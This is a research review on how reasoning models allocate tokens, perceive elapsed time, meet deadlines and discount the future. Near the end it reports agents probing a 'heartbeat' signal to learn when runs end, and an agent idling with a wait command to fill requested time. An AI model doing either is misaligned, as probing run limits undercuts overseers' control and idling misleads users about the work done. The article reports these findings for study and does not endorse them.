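Models can also abandon a promising approach too early. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that models used more tokens as problems became more complex, but beyond a certain point used fewer, even though they had plenty left. Hu and colleagues, who summarise this result in their survey, take it as a sign that the models can't apply a procedure consistently as a problem grows.

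Using fewer tokens on a hopeless problem can also be sensible. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and each token costs $0.00001. A puzzle that takes 10,000 tokens and has a 50% chance of success is worth attempting, because the expected return is $0.50 and the tokens cost $0.10. A larger puzzle that takes 50,000 tokens and has a 20% chance of success is not worth attempting, because the expected return is $0.20 and the tokens cost $0.50. An agent that followed Russell and Wefald's stopping rule would therefore use more tokens as the puzzles grew, then suddenly very few. He et al. found that longer answers barely help on the hardest questions, which also suggests that stopping early loses little.

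This explanation requires the model to detect in some way that the problem is beyond it. The model should then tell the user that it gave up. A model that stops early and presents a wrong solution as correct saves tokens but may do the user more harm than one that fails slowly. The decline that Shojaee and colleagues found could reflect either a reasonable decision to stop or a failure to notice how much work remained, since the token count is the same in both cases.

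A problem can be hard because it is unfamiliar or because it needs a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the length of a model's reasoning often depends on how closely a problem resembles the model's training data, rather than on how much computation the problem needs. Unfamiliarity is a fair guide to difficulty in many cases, and people also take longer over a puzzle in an unusual format. But a model that relied on it would reason too long about an easy problem in strange wording and too briefly about a hard one that looks like a standard exercise.

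The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports on a newer test of whether thinking times add up. If one question takes 300 tokens and an unrelated one takes 500, the two together should presumably take about 800. A model that used 400 or 2,000 would be misjudging the effort needed, and the test can show this without anyone rating how hard either question is. Training models to meet this standard also improved abilities that the training had not targeted. The benchmark started from only 40 tasks, and the researchers didn't test proprietary models because of the expense, so the results may not apply to the leading systems.

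### An early attempt to train the value of computation

In 2024, before most companies offered reasoning models, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, had already tried to teach models when reasoning is worthwhile. They based their training reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. If P₀ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer immediately, P₁ is the probability after it has written *L* tokens of reasoning, and γ is the price of a token, then

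reward = ln P₁ − ln P₀ − γ × *L*

Suppose γ is 0.01. If reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39, which justifies up to about 139 tokens. If it raises the probability from 90% to 95%, the gain is 0.054, which justifies about five tokens. A simple length penalty doesn't depend on how much the reasoning helped. But the logarithm makes an increase from 0.1% to 1% count for more than one from 20% to 80%, even though at 1% the answer will still almost certainly be wrong.

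De Sabbata and colleagues used two small Llama models from Meta, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and questions on science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. Each model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each training question. The researchers kept those with an above-average reward, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times. For comparison, they trained the same models with STaR, an older method that keeps any reasoning that leads to the right answer, however long it is.

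The new method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one, with slightly higher accuracy on both. To test whether the models had learned to fit their reasoning to the question or just to write less, the researchers classed questions as easy if the original model could answer them without reasoning, and hard if it couldn't.

| Model | Training | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions | Reduction on easy questions |
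|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Meta's own | 222 | 221 | 0.5% |
| 3 billion | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% |
| 3 billion | Value of computation | 145 | 72 | 50% |
| 8 billion | Meta's own | 228 | 226 | 0.9% |
| 8 billion | STaR | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| 8 billion | Value of computation | 139 | 89 | 36% |

Meta's standard versions, which had been trained to follow instructions, hardly adjusted their effort to the difficulty of the question. The new reward clearly made the smaller model's reasoning more adaptive. On the larger model, it shortened all answers by about the same proportion, so its advantage over STaR there was shorter answers. On a separate test covering many subjects, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens than with STaR, but its score fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

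The finished models can't calculate the reward they were trained on, because its formula requires the correct answer. On a new question, they rely on whatever rule they learned in training, as the postal sorter does. The reward also didn't account for tool calls. De Sabbata and colleagues point out that a model acting on its own in a digital environment would need a penalty for those too.

### Signals of difficulty inside the model

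Researchers can also look inside a model for an estimate of difficulty. A language model sends each token through a fixed series of stages, called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers fit a simple formula, called a probe, to these numbers to see whether they contain particular information.

According to Hu and colleagues, one study of this kind found that reasoning models can distinguish simple problems from complex ones in their early layers, and that they adjust how deeply they re-examine their work to match. Other probes could detect from certain layers whether an answer was correct. Models that overthink often have this information but use it poorly, so they keep checking an answer that their internal activations indicate is correct.

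A successful probe shows only that the information is present. It may have no effect on what the model does, like a running time saved in a log file that nothing reads. To find out whether a signal affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behavior changes too. They do this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal numbers while it runs.

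Steering changes how much models deliberate. Researchers have found separate patterns for carrying out a step, reflecting on it and switching to another approach. Strengthening the pattern for carrying out a step can suppress excessive deliberation. Steering works best after the model has finished restating the problem, and steering too strongly can make the model return to its original behaviour. Related patterns for going back over earlier steps exist even in models that have had no training in reasoning, which suggests that such training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

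These experiments come close to showing that a model has an internal estimate of the tokens or time a problem needs, but they don't establish it. Strengthening a pattern for carrying out steps could shorten reasoning even in a model with no such estimate. A more direct test would alter the difficulty signal so that an easy problem registered as hard, then check whether the model reasoned for longer. Even a positive result would only show that the difficulty signal affects the length of reasoning, and two equally difficult problems can need very different amounts of tokens or time.

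### Seconds for people, tokens for models

The best-known evidence that models fit their effort to the problem comes from a comparison with people. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* in 2025. It covers seven kinds of reasoning, including arithmetic and puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids; an early version covered four. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people's responses to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends mostly on the hardware.

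The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's response times averaged 0.57 within each kind of task and was 0.97 between tasks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Token counts therefore account for about a third (0.57² = 0.32) of the variation in people's times between problems of the same kind. The correlation between tasks is based on only seven points, one for each task.

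The pattern also appears in tasks with no correct answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, compared people with three leading models on judgements about which content to moderate, using pairs of cases. The models' reasoning effort consistently predicted how long people took. People and models also both spent more effort when the two cases were the same on the most important points, presumably because the choice was closer.

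Three groups objected to de Varda and colleagues' conclusions. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether changing the length of a model's reasoning affected its accuracy. They ran GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two downloadable models, at its three effort levels and with the reasoning removed. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They also compared 12 sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model used a similar number of tokens for both.

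Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and that they reproduce this pattern without allocating computation in response to difficulty. Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argued separately that the written reasoning might influence later text without faithfully showing the computation that produces the answer. Marin Dujmović raised a third objection, that similar behaviour doesn't show that two things work in the same way, and compared the case to a bird and a car.

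De Varda and colleagues replied to all three. According to Hu and Wang's summary of the replies, De Varda and colleagues defended the match as a robust finding that needs an explanation, and claimed only that people and models respond to similar demands, not that they use the same procedure. They told Yueqing Hu that the length of a model's reasoning can reflect how demanding a problem is even if the reasoning doesn't faithfully record a computation. They had already acknowledged, according to MIT News, that a model's written reasoning often contains errors and nonsense even when its answer is right. They told Vankov and colleagues that the length does capture important aspects of complexity, and that very easy problems are close to a minimum.

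### Does changing the effort setting change the match?

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on the effort setting. They gave both GPT-OSS models six of the tasks at low, medium and high effort, leaving out the coloured grids because these seem to depend on vision. The average correlation was almost identical at all three levels. Between tasks, it was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high.

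However, the settings barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low. The settings made more difference on tasks that needed longer reasoning, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had said in advance that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the settings didn't change the length. By that standard, their main result is not very informative, because nearly identical token counts produce nearly identical correlations.

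Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it made some, short of the factor of three they required for moderate evidence. They tested only two models, both from one company.

Hu and Wang nevertheless propose that the setting works as a ceiling on length, while training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens between problems. This would explain why the short arithmetic answers didn't change, since a ceiling affects only answers long enough to reach it. But the results would look much the same if the setting had only a weak effect on these models. GPT-5's token use changed a hundredfold, so such settings aren't weak in general, and Anthropic says that its setting is not a strict budget.

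Their analysis of arithmetic is more informative. They compared sums that differ in one respect, such as whether they have two numbers or three, use one-digit or two-digit numbers, or require carrying a digit, as in 27 + 15. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. The 48 are the same 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that hardly changed the output, so they are not independent. But even 16 out of 16 is strong evidence that the length is not just a fixed amount of padding. This finding also weakens Vankov and colleagues' result for one-digit and two-digit sums, which came from a much smaller set of problems.

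Carrying slowed people down when sums were written in numerals, but not reliably when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference, while the smaller model showed it less clearly. Hu and Wang take this as a sign that the match between people and models extends to fine details. But part of that match is that carrying had no detectable effect on sums written in words for either people or models, which is poor evidence of a common cause.

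They also cite an earlier experiment on distillation, in which a small model learns by copying a larger model's written reasoning. The small models still produced long reasoning, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If models acquired the match only by imitating solutions that are longer for harder problems, as Vankov and colleagues suggest, the small models should have matched human times well. The result suggests that reinforcement learning contributes something that copying doesn't.

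### What a correlation can show

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a model answers just as well without its reasoning, the reasoning tokens were not necessary, whatever their number correlates with. A child might count on her fingers for sums she already knows, and still take longer over larger ones. Timing her would show which sums were larger but not how much work she needed to do. Vankov and colleagues have good evidence that many of the tokens are superfluous on these tasks, and Hu and Wang have good evidence that the number of superfluous tokens still rises with difficulty.

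Neither result shows that a model estimates difficulty and chooses its effort accordingly. A correlation with human times can arise without either. Long multiplication takes more steps with longer numbers, so a program and a person with a pencil both take longer. Their times would correlate almost perfectly, although the program doesn't estimate difficulty. This probably explains some of the match between people and reasoning models, since a problem with more parts takes more steps by almost any method.

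*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) shows that a correlation of this kind can hide a difference between people and models. Both put more effort into harder problems, but a comparison of attempts at the same problem shows that people tend to disengage while models carry on.

An invented example shows how both can be true. People and a model always solve an easy problem, which takes people 10 seconds and the model 1,000 tokens. Both solve a hard problem in half of their attempts. People take 40 seconds when they solve it and give up after 20 seconds when they don't. The model uses 2,000 tokens when it succeeds and 4,000 when it fails.

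| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, average | 10 seconds | 1,000 tokens |
| Hard problem, solved | 40 seconds | 2,000 tokens |
| Hard problem, not solved | 20 seconds | 4,000 tokens |
| Hard problem, average | 30 seconds | 3,000 tokens |

On average, both people and the model spend three times as much effort on the hard problem as on the easy one. But when they are failing at the hard problem, people spend the least effort on it, while the model spends the most. Wang concludes that people and models share a signal of difficulty but have opposite rules for when to stop, and that the length of the reasoning reflects the difficulty signal but doesn't show which stopping rule is being used.

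This seems to conflict with the finding of Shojaee and colleagues that models use fewer tokens on the most complex problems. Both findings can hold, because a model might use fewer tokens on average as problems become too hard for it to solve, yet still use more on its failed attempts at a given problem than on its successful ones. A test that separated the two comparisons and found only one pattern would count against the other finding.

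Persistence isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who gives up on a puzzle can do something more enjoyable, but a model in the middle of a request has no other task to switch to. Training that rewards only correct answers also doesn't reward giving up, though the person who pays for the tokens may prefer that the model stop.

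## Do today's models know how much time passes?

When asked how long it will take to write a program, a language model can draw on plenty of training text about how long such jobs take people. The system that runs it can also put the current time into the prompt. But the model doesn't see the hardware it runs on, its own speed, or the time that has passed since it started writing. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds with network delays, and 20 seconds on a home computer's graphics card. Some companies also offer the same model at several speeds.

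A model that works as an agent, running programs and reading their output, has more evidence of how much time has passed. Log files often contain timestamps, and the agent can usually check the computer's clock.

### Estimates before and after a task

Garikaparthi tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, on 68 tasks such as fixing code, summarising text and writing haikus. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. Before each task, the model estimated how many seconds it would need. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The open models guessed too low, with medians of 0.55 times the true duration for OLMo and 0.78 times for Qwen. GPT-5's estimates tended to be higher for tasks that took longer (a correlation of 0.55), but the open models' estimates were not significantly related to the true durations.

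The models could nearly always tell which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, but one task in these pairs often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore assembled 11 misleading pairs in which the task rated harder generally finished sooner. For example, a beginner's programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while the supposedly trivial task of swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 ordered only 2 of the 11 pairs correctly, which suggests that it assumed harder tasks take longer.

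The result is weaker than it first looks. A model guessing at random would do that badly 3.3% of the time, but if four models guessed independently, at least one would do that badly about one time in eight. GPT-4o also got 6 of the 11 right.

The models' estimates weren't much better after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken it 19. Garikaparthi also set six longer jobs that required tools, such as building a web page. GPT-5 finished each within 75 seconds, after predicting that they would take 6 to 26 times as long as they did. GPT-4o spent about ten minutes on each of four jobs, and afterwards estimated that each had taken about 30 seconds or less.

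Raising GPT-5's effort setting from minimal to high cut its median overestimate of duration from 7.8 times to 3.8 times. Garikaparthi attributes this to the model writing more, which raised the true durations towards the estimates. Qwen3-8B underestimated durations, and its estimates fell further short with reasoning mode on because it produced three to five times as many tokens but didn't allow for them.

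### Newer agents

These models are now old, and most of the tasks were very short. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks, from exam questions to training a small language model. Each model ran in its own company's agent program, Claude Code or Codex, and could check a clock.

Still, 63% of Fable's forecasts, 66% of Astra's and 83% of Sol's were too high. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

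A forecast can be accurate on average without tracking how long each task takes. In an earlier trial on a single kind of programming job, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. When a job took ten times as long, its forecast was only about 1.7 times as long.

In the main study, when one task took ten times as long as another, Fable and Sol forecast that it would take roughly eight times as long, and Astra about thirteen times. That is much better, though part of the improvement may come from the wider mix of tasks. An agent can predict that training a model will take longer than answering a multiple-choice question even if it knows little about its own speed.

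Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by only 7% when it had the full record of its session. Many agents had searched their records for clock readings. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to a factor of about 2.6. Most of the increase in error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions, which leave few other traces of how long they took.

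Without those clues, Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Sol always gave a number, but its estimates were the worst. An agent that can't tell how long it has been working is easier to manage if it reports this.

### Does longer text mean more time?

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* proposes that a model might estimate time from the amount of text. In its first experiment, six open models each read 300 pairs of chatbot answers and judged which answer had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 92%, and rose to between 93% and 100% when the prompt included token counts.

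The researchers then added false timestamps that made the longer answer appear to have taken less time, while still showing the token counts. The correct response was to rely on the timestamps. The two smallest models did so less than 17% of the time and the two larger ordinary models less than half the time, but the two reasoning models did so 94% and 99% of the time.

This shows that models can infer that longer text takes longer to write, and that reasoning models can override that inference when they have better evidence. It doesn't show that a model notices time passing while it writes, because a person could do equally well at the task by comparing two printed pages.

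The second experiment added a plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 test questions. Answers became about 11% shorter on common-sense questions, 8% shorter on school mathematics and 6% shorter on difficult science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the first two sets and mostly rose slightly on the third, so the models don't seem to have skipped necessary steps. They may simply have learned that people who ask for a quick answer want a short one.

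In the third experiment, a game called BombRush, the model had to find a hidden bomb on an 8 × 8 grid before it exploded. Every 500 tokens of reasoning took 5 seconds off the countdown, and the model saw the remaining time before each move. Two of the four models tested wrote less per move as the time ran down, most clearly the reasoning model QwQ-32B. In a version with a treasure instead of a bomb and no time limit, the models' token use stayed steady. One model hardly changed in either version, but its reasoning was already brief.

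### Information that has gone out of date

Time also passes between a user's messages. If an agent looked up a share price and the user asks for it again ten seconds later, the old figure is usually still good enough. After an hour, the agent should look it up again. But it doesn't need to look up the radius of the Earth again, even after a long gap.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built 1,864 conversations of this kind and gave each one three different delays before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear verdicts and compared those verdicts with the choices of 18 models. A model's score is the average of its success rates on cases that need a new call and cases that don't, so a model that always calls the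 tool scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, as expected given that the models had no information about the delay. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models made more tool calls with timestamps, but in both kinds of case. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests they judged elapsed time by the number of messages. Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

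A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples considerably helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained several small open models on some of the scenarios, and the models improved greatly on scenarios they hadn't seen. This suggests that the models could learn to use timestamps but previously had little reason to.

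### What a countdown repairs

An agent that holds out too long in a negotiation loses the deal. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. The software timed each message as if it were spoken aloud at 150 words a minute. A typical message of 93 words took about 37 seconds. The prompt explained this rule, so an agent could have estimated much of the elapsed time by adding up the words.

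Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in only 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit once, at the start, and in 32% when every message showed the seconds remaining. The offers were about equally good in both versions, but the agents accepted them more often with the countdown. When the limit was a number of messages instead of seconds, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so they were able to negotiate.

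Lack of information was only part of the problem. Repeatedly reminding the agents to act urgently, without giving any numbers, led to even more deals than the countdown. Sehgal and colleagues later told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Time limit stated once | Told to track the time | Countdown |
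|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently estimate the time well enough to benefit, but it only did so usefully when told to. The same instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini, and it seriously hurt that model's results in a version without the charge for speaking time. Reasoning can also use up the time it is meant to help manage. Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31% of negotiations with its reasoning mode off but in none with it on, because it then wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message.

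A visible token budget would solve less of this problem than a countdown would. A budget of 2,000 remaining tokens shows how much more the model may write, but converting that into seconds requires the model's speed. The token count also doesn't change while the model waits for a tool or a reply.

### Told to work for an hour

Users sometimes want an agent to keep working for a set time, such as improving a program overnight. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by adding one instruction to each task, telling the agent to work on it for a full period ranging from one minute to 60 hours. They gave each agent every task three times, and the longest period was usually 16 times the shortest. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested period.

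| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss, as a factor | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It responded more to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. Having a clock didn't help if Fable checked it too late. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. The agent program also affected timing. On a smaller set of tasks, Astra was on time in 61% of runs in Codex but only 27% in Claude Code, and Fable usually took longer in Codex than in Claude Code. But Fable was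 on time in at most 5% of runs in either program, so most of the gap between Astra and Fable comes from the models.

Astra kept time well but didn't always use the time it had. The researchers examined 49 of its on-time runs on tasks that required tools. Near the end of the period, it was still improving its result or running a necessary job in 11 runs and re-checking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it seemed to have finished and then ran a command that made the computer wait until the time was up.

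Waiting like this fills the requested time without doing what the user presumably wanted, though there may have been little left to do. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same when given its longest time as when given its shortest. But stopping early mattered on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

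The study used only one wording of the instruction and ran each combination of agent, task and period once. It also measured whether agents could fill a period, not whether they could act at the right moment. *Words to World* (2026) tested the timing of actions in interactive physical environments, where an agent may have to schedule an action and then check that it worked. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of the 15 tasks that had them, and Astra and Sol each did so on 8.

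Better timekeeping could also help an agent evade control. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, apparently from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an outside "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end. They add that stopping early or sleeping is not in itself evidence that an agent is trying to evade its monitors.

### Does a model prefer sooner to later?

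An agent could track time perfectly and still not care whether it finished a task today or next year. Researchers usually study models' preferences by asking them to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) argues that language models' preferences form coherent value systems and don't merely repeat biases from training. Temporal discounting is one of the features the paper analyses.

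In *LLM economicus?* (2024), researchers measured how much immediate money a model treats as equal to a later sum. They used amounts of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and fitted the answers to a hyperbolic curve:

value now = *x* / (1 + *k* × *d*)

Here *x* is the later sum, *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the discounting. If a model treated $100 in a year as equal to $50 now, *k* would be 1 per year, and $100 in ten years would be worth about $9 now. All the models tested discounted future money more steeply than people do. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

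Such answers are weak evidence of how an agent would behave, because the models received no money and didn't have to wait. A model might also be predicting how a typical person would answer, in which case the curve reflects that prediction rather than a preference that guides the model's own work.

The behaviour in *AgentTime* doesn't reveal a time preference either. Fable stopped early on long requests, but it also overran most of the short ones, which an impatient agent would be unlikely to do. Astra's long sessions aren't evidence of patience, because the user had asked for them.

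A more direct test would let an agent choose between handing in a result now and continuing for a better one, with a clock visible and no instruction about how long to work. Researchers could vary the delay and the improvement, then check whether the agent's choices matched its answers about money. They could also tell it that the user was in no hurry. If its choices then changed completely, the agent had probably been acting on a guess about the user's time preference rather than a time preference of its own.
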